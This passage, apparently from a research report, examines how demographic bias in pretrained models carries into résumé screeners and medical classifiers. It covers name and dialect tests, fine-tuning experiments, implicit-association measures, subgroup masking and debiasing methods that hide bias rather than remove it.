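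On average, non-White candidates lost an advantage in the larger falls and did not end up below White candidates, although Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe these falls as a penalty. One model, Mistral, did score them 1.27 points lower than White candidates under the cultural-fit wording. All these effects are probably larger than they would be in practice, because the profiles gave no qualifications and so left the models little to judge except the label. Still, an employer testing its screener should use its own postings, since a result from neutral wording may not hold for them.

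### Are names a good stand-in for race?

Critics of name tests point out that names signal class, education and nationality as well as race. Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers to rate the 30 names in their benchmark. The volunteers identified the intended race every time, but 56% of their ratings of Black names also indicated lower social status, while none of their ratings of White names did. In 95% of ratings of Hispanic names, they took the person to be born abroad. Morla and colleagues acknowledge that a gap in such a test therefore reflects everything the name suggests.

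Kline and colleagues checked whether employers were responding to class. Parents' income and education differ between names within the same racial group, so if class explained the gap, some Black names should have done worse than others. They detected no differences between first names of the same race and sex, or between surnames of the same race. This supports the view that employers were responding to race, although the study could have missed small differences. A language model may also react to names differently from a recruiter.

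A model's association between a name and status also need not affect its decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a model may link a surname to an elite university without favouring that surname when it chooses between candidates. For some purposes, it also matters less whether the model associates a name with race or with poverty. An applicant called Lakisha who loses an interview because of her name has lost it either way, though the distinction may matter in court and for repairing the model.

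Using several kinds of signal helps, but their results do not always agree. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. Three largely separate lists of names changed the answers in almost the same way, with a correlation of about 0.99. But the changes produced by Black and White names also correlated at about 0.99, so much of the agreement may come from adding a name. Names produced little or no average racial gap, while explicit labels and African American English often produced gaps, sometimes in opposite directions. A screener that passes a name test may therefore still discriminate when an application signals race in another way.

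### Comparing the pretrained model with the finished system

Running the same matched test on a pretrained model and on the system fine-tuned from it gives weak initial evidence about whether a bias was inherited. If both favour men, the fine-tuned system may have inherited the preference. If only the fine-tuned system does, fine-tuning is the more likely source.

A base model may not answer a yes-or-no question reliably, so the tester can compare the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no" as the next word. The hypothetical résumé screener instead produces scores through a last layer that the pretrained model lacks, so the tester has to put the two models' gaps on a common scale, for example by dividing each gap by the standard deviation of that model's scores.

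Comparisons of training stages show that bias sometimes persists and sometimes changes. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that instruction training generally raised models' expertise scores but left the ranking of demographic groups much the same. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) compares a text-matching model for recruitment with the pretrained model it came from, using online biographies from 28 occupations. One fine-tuning method produced no statistically significant change in gender bias, although the data are also compatible with a small reduction. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) tracks age bias in hiring across training stages, but only in one model family, Olmo. The bias worsened significantly when the developer trained the model on example answers, and hardly changed in the two later stages.

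The screener could have learned the same preference from the managers' past decisions, so even close agreement between the two tests does not prove that it inherited the preference from the pretrained model. The two tests may also share a flaw, such as using women's names that are less familiar than the men's.

Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. If the screener inherited a three-point preference for men and fine-tuning on the employer's files shifted it three points towards women, the finished system would show no gap. To separate these possibilities, researchers need controlled experiments that change the pretrained model and the fine-tuning data independently.

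## Does bias in a pretrained model survive fine-tuning?

Bias in a pretrained model sometimes survives fine-tuning. It clearly survived in some experiments, but in others, changing the pretrained model made almost no difference to the finished system. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how much of the network the researchers retrained and what their fine-tuning data contained.

Steed and colleagues distinguish two forms of the bias transfer hypothesis. The strong form is that pretrained stereotypes survive fine-tuning and do harm. The weak form is that the pretrained model at least mostly determines whatever harm the finished system does. Even the weak form is demanding, because it is false whenever the fine-tuning data matter more. An employer with a screening model can ask the easier question of whether a bias in the downloaded model contributes to a disparity at all.

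### How fine-tuning can leave a bias untouched

Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning leaves a network's features at their pretrained values in some directions. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) uses a linear classifier to show how a bias can survive in such directions. The classifier gives an input x a score, w·x, a weighted sum of its features, and converts the score into a probability, σ(w·x). It is biased along a direction v if moving the input in that direction changes the score a lot, meaning that w·v is far from zero.

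Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, w₀, and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the error on each example. For an example xᵢ with the label yᵢ, which is 1 or 0, the step is proportional to:

(σ(w·xᵢ) − yᵢ) xᵢ

The part in brackets is a single number, the size of the error. Each step therefore adds some multiple of xᵢ to the weights or subtracts it. After any number of steps on n examples, the weights are:

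w = w₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

The numbers c₁ to cₙ depend on how training went. Now take a direction v at right angles to every fine-tuning example, so that xᵢ·v is zero for all of them. Then:

w·v = w₀·v + c₁(x₁·v) + … + cₙ(xₙ·v) = w₀·v

The classifier is exactly as sensitive to v as it was before fine-tuning. Longer training changes the c's, but they all multiply zero.

Suppose a screener uses three features: years of experience, a skills test score, and whether the applicant attended a women's college, coded as 1 or 0. Pretraining has left a weight of −2 on the third. If nobody in the employer's files attended a women's college, that feature is 0 in every fine-tuning example and its weight stays at −2. When a graduate of a women's college then applies, with experience and test results that would otherwise give her a score of 1, she scores −1. Her estimated chance of an invitation falls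 from 73% to 27%. Testing the screener on more of the employer's old files would not have revealed the problem.

Small datasets leave many such directions. A hundred examples can span at most a hundred directions, so a classifier with 768 features would keep its pretrained behaviour in at least 668 directions. In practice, this behaviour is less fully preserved. Many training recipes shrink every weight slightly at each step, which would gradually weaken even unused weights, and in a deep network, changing the response to one feature can alter the response to others.

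### Tests on images

To see whether real networks behave like this, Salman and colleagues planted a bias in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They put a small yellow square on some of the dog pictures and left the labels alone, so that a network trained on them would associate the square with dogs. After fine-tuning the network on other collections, they added the square to new pictures and counted how often the network misclassified a picture that it had classified correctly without the square.

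They also tried more natural biases. One network learned to tell dogs from cats using photographs in which dogs, but never cats, appeared with people. Another learned to tell old faces from young ones using 4,000 old men, 1,000 old women, 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women. They then fine-tuned this second network on 10,000 other faces in which age and sex were uncorrelated.

The last experiment tested biases that networks pick up from ordinary ImageNet training, rather than planted ones. Such networks associate a chain-like pattern with the label "chainlink fence" and a yellow disc with "tennis ball". The researchers fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include neither, and then laid the pattern or the disc over the test pictures. The networks' predictions shifted heavily towards particular classes, while those of networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch stayed nearly evenly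 spread.

| Bias in the pretrained network | Fine-tuning data | Only the last layer trained | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square suggests a dog | No squares | Survived | Survived, but weaker |
| Yellow square suggests a dog | Squares spread evenly over all classes | Survived in part | Removed |
| People suggest a dog | Cats and dogs without people | Survived | Survived |
| Men look old, women look young | Women only, half of them old | Survived | Survived |
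| Men look old, women look young | Both sexes, half of each old | Survived | Survived |
| Chain pattern and yellow disc | CIFAR-10, with no fences or balls | Survived | Survived |

The second row is the most encouraging for an employer, because data that contradicted the planted bias removed it as long as every layer could change. But balanced data did not fully remove the link between sex and age, even with every layer trained. The difference may arise because a square is easy to separate from a dog, while the visual signs of a person's age and sex overlap.

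The ImageNet biases survived fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 because none of its 50,000 training pictures taught the network to change its response to fences or balls, not because there were too few pictures.

The strength of the original bias poorly predicted how much of it survived fine-tuning. Putting the square on more dog pictures made the pretrained network more sensitive to it, but the fine-tuned networks showed no clear trend. Salman and colleagues ran most of these tests on one small network design, ResNet-18. When they repeated the basic test on other designs, training all the layers left less of the planted bias than it did in ResNet-18, so the last column may overstate the problem for other networks.

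### Evidence that the fine-tuning data matter more

Steed and colleagues reached a very different conclusion with text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on two tasks. The first was De-Arteaga and colleagues' occupation task, using more than 400,000 biographies with the pronouns removed. The second was flagging toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Systems that flag toxic comments tend to also flag harmless ones that mention groups such as gay people.

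Before fine-tuning, they altered the pretrained model in several ways. They added random noise to the numbers that represent individual words. For the biographies, they also used SentDebias, which estimates the directions that carry a bias in a model's representations and subtracts them. In the most drastic version, they skipped pretraining and started from random weights.

In the occupation task, none of these changes made much difference to the bias. Surgeons whose biographies had used "he" remained about 1.3 times as likely to be classified correctly as those whose biographies had used "she", at every level of SentDebias. Without pretraining, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 80.4%, but mostly the same occupations showed gender gaps. In the toxicity task, adding noise or skipping pretraining modestly reduced the median bias but did not shrink the largest biases, such as the one against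 the word "gay".

The researchers then used regression to compare the two possible sources. For the biographies, the equation was roughly:

log(women's true positive rate ÷ men's) = β₀ + β₁ × upstream bias + β₂ × share of "she" biographies + controls

The upstream bias is the pretrained model's preference for "she" or "he" with each occupation, and β₂ captures how strongly the fine-tuning data associate the occupation with women. Under the strong hypothesis, β₁ should be the larger effect. But a fall of 0.3 in the upstream measure, about what SentDebias achieved for nurses, went with a change of only 0.5% in the ratio of true positive rates, while a 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies went with a change of 6.5%. Pretraining played a bigger role in the toxicity task, where an increase of one standard deviation in the pretrained model's negativity about a group went with a 3.7% rise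 in false positives. However, a 10% increase in toxic mentions of the group in the fine-tuning data went with a 6.3% rise.

Before this adjustment, upstream and downstream bias correlated at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for toxicity. Steed and colleagues attribute most of the correlation to the pretraining and fine-tuning text reflecting the same culture.

These results show that the fine-tuning data were enough to produce the disparities. They don't show what effect pretraining would have if the fine-tuning data were better, because when two sources can each produce the same gap, removing one changes little. In the same paper, equalising the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies within each occupation hardly changed the pretrained model's gaps. Removing every comment that mentioned the identity terms from the toxicity data left the pattern of the pretrained model's biases almost unchanged,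 with a correlation of 0.93 before and after. In a model without pretraining, the correlation was 0.09.

The pretrained model also labelled the word "gay" as toxic when it appeared alone. Steed and colleagues suggest that it had picked up the association from pejorative uses on the web. Their paper is known mainly as evidence against bias transfer, but this is a fairly clear case of it. The case resembles the linear example because the word was missing from the fine-tuning data, so nothing there could correct what the model had learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning data that mentions the groups does not necessarily correct the bias either, since even a few mentions in biased data were enough to give the model without pretraining the same biases.

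Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), working at the bank Wells Fargo, repeated much of this work with BERT in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*. Rebalancing the biographies again had little effect. They also searched for words whose representations in BERT were close to "he" or "she", and deleted the top 75 from the biographies. Without those words, the pretrained model's gaps shrank in every occupation. This suggests that rebalancing fails partly because it leaves indirect signs of gender in place. The paper's title is too strong, though, because in the toxicity task, deleting identity terms seemed to help only when the model had no pretraining.

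Both studies used far more data than most employers have. Steed and colleagues trained on over 320,000 biographies, 80% of the total, whereas a firm might have a few thousand applications. The choice of pretrained model can also affect how much fine-tuning data change the model's bias. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) tested systems that judge the sentiment of Bengali text and reports that the direction of gender bias could shift with the fine-tuning dataset. A model pretrained specifically on Bengali was easier to change than a multilingual one.

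### Image-and-text models, and prompting

CLIP models represent pictures and text in a shared space, so a photograph is close to its caption. Many systems that answer questions about pictures use a CLIP model to process the image. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) connected each of ten CLIP models, which had similar accuracy but different amounts of bias, to the same language model. They froze both models and trained only a small network between them, always on the same data.

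They then looked for a correlation between bias before and after, using 28 combinations of bias measure, task and personal characteristic. None of the correlations was statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06). They suggest that training the connecting network makes different CLIP models' representations more alike by forcing them into the form that the language model requires. The average similarity between the representations rose from 0.940 to 0.994, where 1 means identical.

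The data from Ramos and colleagues are too limited to support their conclusion that pretraining bias becomes largely irrelevant. With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. A bias that all ten models share would not appear in a correlation. The measurements also depended on the pictures used. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on pictures of guitars. Still, the study shows that a frozen component does not always pass on its biases in a predictable way, especially when a trained network sits between it and the decision.

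Prompting is the opposite extreme, since it changes no weights. *Bias after Prompting*, by researchers at Apple, tests four language models on sentences that contain two occupations and a pronoun, such as "The carpenter called the nurse because she was late." The model has to work out who the pronoun refers to. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers compared how often a model chose that occupation when the pronoun was "he" and when it was "she". They measured this first from the model's next-word probabilities and then from its answers to a multiple-choice prompt.

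The two sets of results had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. In a separate question-answering test, the correlations were at least 0.98 for age and 0.99 for socioeconomic status, but as low as 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation. When Llama 3 8B was given 20 to 100 worked examples in the prompt, including examples that contradicted the stereotypes, the correlation for gender stayed at 0.90 or higher.

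A high correlation means that the same occupations lean the same way, but the bias can still shrink. A simple prompt reduced its average size in Llama 3 70B from 22% to about 10%. Telling Llama 3 8B that most drummers are women, along with similar reversals of stereotypes, cut its average bias from 28% to 9%. But a stronger version of that prompt, about "all" drummers, hardly changed the pattern across occupations in Falcon 40B. Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so it is perhaps unsurprising that the associations persist, though the paper makes no claim about causes. An employer that builds a screener by prompting a model can reasonably use the model's existing biases as a first guess at the screener's.

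Developers' own instruction training also seems to preserve much of the pattern. *Bias after Prompting* compares two base models with their instruction-trained versions and finds correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, although the average bias in one of them, Mistral 7B, fell from 41% to 34%. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports that a weight change developed to reduce bias in a base model also reduced it in the instruction-trained version, which suggests that instruction training had not thoroughly reorganised the bias. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports similar evidence for cognitive biases from cross-tuning experiments, which swap both models and instruction data.

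### A medical case: chest X-rays

Some builders have to freeze the pretrained model because they can't access it directly. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) examined a proprietary model that outsiders could use only through an interface that accepted an X-ray and returned a list of features. Its developers had pretrained it on ordinary photographs and then on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States, over 700,000 of them from India.

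Glocker and colleagues took 127,118 X-rays of 42,884 patients from CheXpert, a public dataset. They trained three classifiers of increasing complexity on the model's features. For comparison, they used a standard image network pretrained on ordinary photographs and fine-tuned on the same X-rays.

They first compared the features of men and women, and of Asian, Black and white patients, along the three directions in which the features varied most. The differences were significant in 10 of 12 comparisons for the proprietary model and 4 of 12 for the standard network.

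They then measured performance as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, with the cut-off set so that 20% of all patients without a condition were flagged. A classifier that caught 70% of cases would score 0.5. Compared with each classifier's average over all groups, performance was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women in recognising scans with no finding, and 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients in detecting pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The test sets were balanced for race, age and disease rates, so differences in these are unlikely to explain the gaps. The standard network's gaps were substantially smaller.

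This is good evidence of a disparity in systems built on the model, but weaker evidence of where the disparity came from. The two approaches differed in network design, pretraining data and whether the main network was frozen. Glocker and colleagues think freezing may be part of the explanation, but they could not trace the source of the bias because they knew too little about the training data.

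Later studies have found gaps in models not fine-tuned for a particular hospital. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested CheXzero, which learned from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports and can look for a condition described in words. On a Spanish dataset, the rate of missed cases differed between women and men by more than five percentage points for 31 of 48 findings. On 666 X-rays from CheXpert, the model's gaps were larger than those of three radiologists.

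Fine-tuning does not reliably close such gaps. In *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025), full fine-tuning made most of the models less fair, and only GLoRIA became generally fairer. The fine-tuning data may have introduced some of the unfairness, so these results do not measure how much the models inherited from pretraining.

Newer work also suggests that a model whose features clearly reveal race is not necessarily the one that performs most unequally across racial groups. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, compared several ways of building classifiers on Rad-DINO, a frozen chest X-ray model. The most accurate method did not consistently reduce the gaps between groups. When they varied which layers the classifier used, the early layers revealed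 patients' race least clearly but produced the largest gaps.

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, came closer to testing cause and effect. They erased the information in frozen models' features that a linear classifier could use to identify sex, race and age, then trained new classifiers on what remained. This reduced the gaps between age groups in underdiagnosis, the rate at which a system calls sick patients healthy. Since the erasure altered only the features, something in them must have contributed to those gaps. This could include medically useful information, because many diseases become more common with age.

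### When is a bias likely to survive?

Bias is more likely to survive when fine-tuning freezes the pretrained weights or changes them only slightly. In the yellow-square experiments, when only the last layer was trained, even data that contradicted the bias did not fully remove it. LoRA falls between a frozen network and full fine-tuning, but neither Salman and colleagues nor the main study of dataset size tested it.

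In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) pretrained one network to tell men from women, which made its features strongly gendered, and three others to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all the layers of each network on 1,024 pictures to recognise one of 11 attributes. For seven attributes, the gendered network ended up no more biased than the others. For the other four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes), it had a larger gap between women's and men's false positive rates.

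More data removed the difference, but it took about 4,096 pictures for bags under the eyes and only about 512 for earrings. Bags under the eyes are harder for a network to detect, and in these data they were also more closely tied to one sex, so gender remained a more useful cue for predicting them.

Small changes to the fine-tuning data also helped. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. Raising that to 30% reduced the gap in false positive rates from 46 to 27 percentage points, with no loss of performance. At 40%, the gap was five points, but performance fell slightly. Wang and Russakovsky found something similar when pretraining had left a group out. They took a network pretrained mostly on pictures from richer countries and fine-tuned it on 128 pictures. When 10% of those came from a more diverse collection, the network recognised 8.4% of household objects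 in that collection. With 20%, it recognised 21.7%, more than a network pretrained on diverse pictures had recognised with 10%.

These thresholds won't carry over directly to a résumé screener. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that biases survived fine-tuning on balanced data because Salman and colleagues had frozen most of the network. That explanation fits the results for yellow squares but not those for faces, where some bias remained after every layer was trained on 10,000 pictures.

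The employer's first check is whether its files include people from the group in question, with the schools, career breaks and other details that might lead the pretrained model to rate them lower. The decisions about those people also need to have been fair. Otherwise the bias can persist without affecting anyone in the files, so an audit based on them would miss it. If none of 50,000 past applications mentions deafness, fine-tuning may barely change how the screener responds to a deaf applicant.

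## What do tests of outputs miss?

A system can pass an audit of its decisions and still contain a representational bias that harms people later. This can happen if the test data lack the feature that triggers the bias, if the model responds only to indirect signals of group membership, if averages hide a subgroup's results, or if a repair improves the measured score without removing the underlying association. Tests of a model's associations can reveal some of these biases, but they have predicted unequal decisions poorly, so a bad result justifies further investigation but doesn't prove harm.

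### When the test data lack the trigger

If nothing in an employer's files triggers a bias, it can survive fine-tuning and also escape an audit that uses those files. Suppose the hypothetical employer audits its résumé screener on past applications, nearly all of them in standard English. Half of the applicants in group A pass, and so do half of those in group B, so the impact ratio is 1.00. The employer then adds a question that applicants answer in their own words. Now 40% of group B's applications contain a marker of the group's dialect, and the screener passes only 10% of those. Everyone else still passes at 50%:

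group B's pass rate = 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%

impact ratio = 34% ÷ 50% = 0.68

The model's weights are the same before and after. A bigger audit of the old applications would only have measured the 50% more precisely.

The result also depends on how common the marker is. If a share s of group B has it, the impact ratio is 1 − 0.8s, which is at least 0.8 unless s exceeds 25%. At s = 20%, the ratio is 0.84, so the screener passes the four-fifths rule even though applicants with the marker succeed only a fifth as often as everyone else. An audit of live decisions could find the problem by examining those applicants separately, but by then the screener would have rejected many of them.

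### Dialect as a signal of race

Dialect is a realistic trigger. Sociolinguists study attitudes to it by playing people recordings in two dialects and asking what the speakers are like. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted this method to language models. They put tweets into prompts that never mentioned race, such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be", and compared the probabilities of adjectives like "intelligent" and "lazy" as the next word. One set of texts paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English.

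The researchers tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that GPT-4 linked most strongly to African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When asked about African Americans directly, its top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The models' associations with the dialect resembled the racial stereotypes in a 1933 survey of Americans more closely than those in later surveys, up to 2012.

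Dialect also affected hypothetical decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose the death penalty over life in prison in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. The researchers found that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against all departures from standard English could adequately explain the stereotypes. The experiments give little idea of how large the effect would be in hiring, because the models had almost nothing to judge except dialect, while a screener would also have qualifications.

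Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, whose training included human ratings of its answers. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives the models linked to African Americans rose from −0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. For speakers of African American English, it rose only from −1.15 to −1.03. A developer who tested only direct questions would have concluded that the training had worked. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models, and other differences between them may have contributed.

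The dialect bias has appeared in later models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 to rate each tweet in the same 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. All three models rated the standard versions as more articulate, by 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations. The gaps generally grew when a model saw both versions side by side, by an average of 52% in DeepSeek-V3.

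Unlike Hofmann and colleagues, Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect often made the bias worse. The two results may be compatible, because Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans as a group, while Kondapally and colleagues labelled individual tweets as African American English. A model could learn to praise a group in general and still rate a text lower when it is labelled as that group's dialect.

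Other tests from 2026 gave more mixed results. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), Claude Haiku chose "janitor" over "software engineer" for 14 of 15 texts in African American English, compared with 8 of 15 in standard English. But the samples are small, and across the three models tested, dialect made little difference to this choice. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that all six models tested gave standard English continuations a higher probability, even after a text in African American English. In a multiple-choice version, though, Gemma-3 chose the matching dialect 63% of the time. A preference for writing in standard English also doesn't show that a model would reject an applicant who doesn't write in it.

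### Models that reject stereotypes when asked

A model can also avoid stereotypes when asked direct questions but follow them in an apparently harmless task. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) first gave GPT-4 standard bias tests. When a question invited a stereotype but didn't include enough information to answer it, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time.

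They then adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair groups with words. A model can't take a test of reaction times in the same way, so the researchers gave it a list of words and asked it to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each. If half the words concern family and half concern careers, the score is:

bias = share of Julia's words that concern family + share of Ben's words that concern careers − 1

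If Julia gets all the family words and Ben gets all the career words, the score is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If 4 of Julia's 7 words concern family and 4 of Ben's 7 concern careers, the score is 4/7 + 4/7 − 1, or about 0.14. Zero means no overall preference, and a negative score means the reverse of the stereotype.

Eight models showed bias on average for 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. In one example, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black". This result is weaker evidence of racial bias than it looks because both words also have meanings unrelated to race. With African names, the bias was smaller but remained.

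Bai and colleagues also tested decisions. They had GPT-4 write short profiles of a Black and a White candidate and then recommend one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. It recommended the White candidate for the executive job more often. The bias was smaller when they asked about one person at a time. For example, GPT-4 approved of female students studying science 91% of the time and humanities 100%.

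When the association score was one point higher, the odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its word pairings may have influenced the decision that followed. It also had to choose between people with no stated difference in ability, and the link might be much weaker when an employer compares real qualifications.

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test on newer models, using 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias. They also tested whether the scores changed when models worked through a problem in writing before answering:

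| Model | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The bias had clearly survived in these models, but reasoning greatly reduced it in two of the four rows. The OpenAI result is harder to interpret because it compares two different models. The Claude result does not have this problem, and suggests an auditor should test a screener with the reasoning setting the employer uses.

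*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, November 2026) applied the word test to Dutch street language. The researchers asked models to assign 75 street words and their standard equivalents to one of two names, only one of which suggested a migrant background. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80, while Qwen3-30B scored 0.05. The dialect developed among communities that included migrants from Turkey, Morocco and Suriname, so a high score partly reflects accurate knowledge of who speaks it. It does not show that a model would treat the speakers worse.

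Oldenhof and colleagues also question the word "implicit". In psychology it refers to automatic thought, but a model taking the word test writes down its choices. They suggest "indirect" may be a better word. The word test still examines only outputs, not the model's internal states, but it measures something different from a hiring audit.

Names are only one indirect signal, and they convey traits such as age or wealth poorly. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) used customs and physical characteristics instead. Llama-3.1-8B declined to give a stereotyped answer about a person described as Muslim or named Mohammed, but gave one when the prompt described someone who prays five times a day. To check the clues, the researchers asked 110 people which group each one suggested, and kept 60 of the 140 clues. They dropped race entirely because people did not agree closely enough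 on any of its clues.

In the open-weight models, bias on questions without enough information to answer was more than six times as high with these clues as with explicit labels. Adding worked examples to the prompt reduced this bias by 79%, but bias about caste remained four times as high as bias about any other category. A résumé can contain many of these clues, such as a religious charity or a regional festival.

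### When averages hide a subgroup

An audit can contain the right applicants and still combine them in a way that hides the problem. In this invented example, each cell shows how many of 100 applicants passed:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 30 | 70 | 50% |
| Black applicants | 70 | 30 | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The impact ratio is 1.00 for both sex and race, but Black women and White men pass 43% as often as Black men and White women. New York City's audits would detect this because they compare combinations of sex and race. They would miss a similar pattern involving dialect, disability or age, which the city doesn't require audits to cover.

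*Monocultural Biases* gives a less extreme example from ten language models used for hiring. It measures systemic exclusion, which occurs when every model rejects the same applicant. After post-training, the overall rate was 17.3%, but rates for combined demographic groups ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%. An audit of one employer's screener would miss this problem because it does not show whether other employers' screeners would reject the same applicants.

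Opposite errors can also cancel out within a group. Suppose a model rates the standard-English version of a text one point higher in half of all pairs and one point lower in the other half. The average difference is zero, even though the model rated the two versions differently in every pair. Kondapally and colleagues therefore also averaged the size of each difference, regardless of direction, which gives 1 in this case. Random variation between answers can make this measure positive even without any bias. They reduced that variation by running each rating five times and taking the most common score.

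### When a repair improves only the score

The oldest evidence for this problem comes from word vectors, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Early methods for removing gender bias often looked for a gender direction, g, for example by comparing the vectors for "he" and "she". If g has length 1, subtracting a word's component in that direction gives:

w′ = w − (w·g)g

The new vector has no component along g, because w′·g = w·g − w·g = 0. By that measure, the bias has gone. But the subtraction leaves every other direction alone. In this simplified example, the first number is the gender component and the second stands for everything else:

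| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| Receptionist | (−0.5, 0.7) | (0, 0.7) |
| Engineer | (0.6, −0.7) | (0, −0.7) |
| Mechanic | (0.5, −0.8) | (0, −0.8) |

Removing the gender direction from word vectors can leave "nurse" close to "receptionist" and far from "engineer". A program that sorts the words by distance would then recover the same two groups as before. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed this with real word vectors in *Lipstick on a Pig*. After each of two debiasing methods, they could still recover gender bias from the distances between supposedly neutral words, and they concluded that the methods mostly hid the bias.

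In *How Far Can It Go?* (2023), Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues found much the same in BERT and ALBERT, which represent each word in its context. They trained a classifier to tell representations of words like "she" from those of words like "he", then applied it to words like "nurse" and "engineer". Significant gender information remained after each of three debiasing methods. Two standard bias scores also gave conflicting results about which methods worked. In BERT, one method sharply improved the first score and worsened the second, while another did the reverse.

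In Steed and colleagues' experiments, the debiasing method SentDebias barely changed gender gaps in predicted occupations. They measured the pretrained model's bias with a version of Kurita and colleagues' score. Tokpo and colleagues argue that this version doesn't suit SentDebias, which leaves the model's inner layers unchanged and can lower the score without removing the stereotype. The gaps may therefore have persisted partly because the bias was still there. But Steed and colleagues also found similar gaps in a model with no pretraining, and bias left over from pretraining can't explain those.

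Repairs to a model's answers can have the same limitation. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap between the two versions' ratings narrowed for about half the traits and widened for others. When it rated the two versions together, the results were even less consistent. An employer should test a repaired system in a format that the repair did not use.

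### Do internal measures predict unequal decisions?

An auditor could measure biased associations instead of decisions if the associations reliably led to biased decisions. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether they do, using word vectors. They measured bias within the vectors with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which checks whether, for example, male words lie closer to career words than female words do. They made the vectors more or less biased, then used them to build systems that detected hate speech or worked out who a pronoun referred to.

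One study of hundreds of models in English and Spanish found no correlation between WEAT and unequal error rates that held in every setting. The clearest positive correlation was moderate and appeared only in a pronoun task with one of two types of word vector. Some other correlations were negative.

This is partly because the two tests often measured different things. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis using the same words in both tests. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed weak or absent for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) recalculated an internal measure that had correlated strongly with outcomes, using a different dataset, and the correlation almost disappeared (r² = 0.025). An internal measure may therefore work well when its designers match it closely to the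 task, but a general bias score for a downloaded model is weak evidence about a particular screener.

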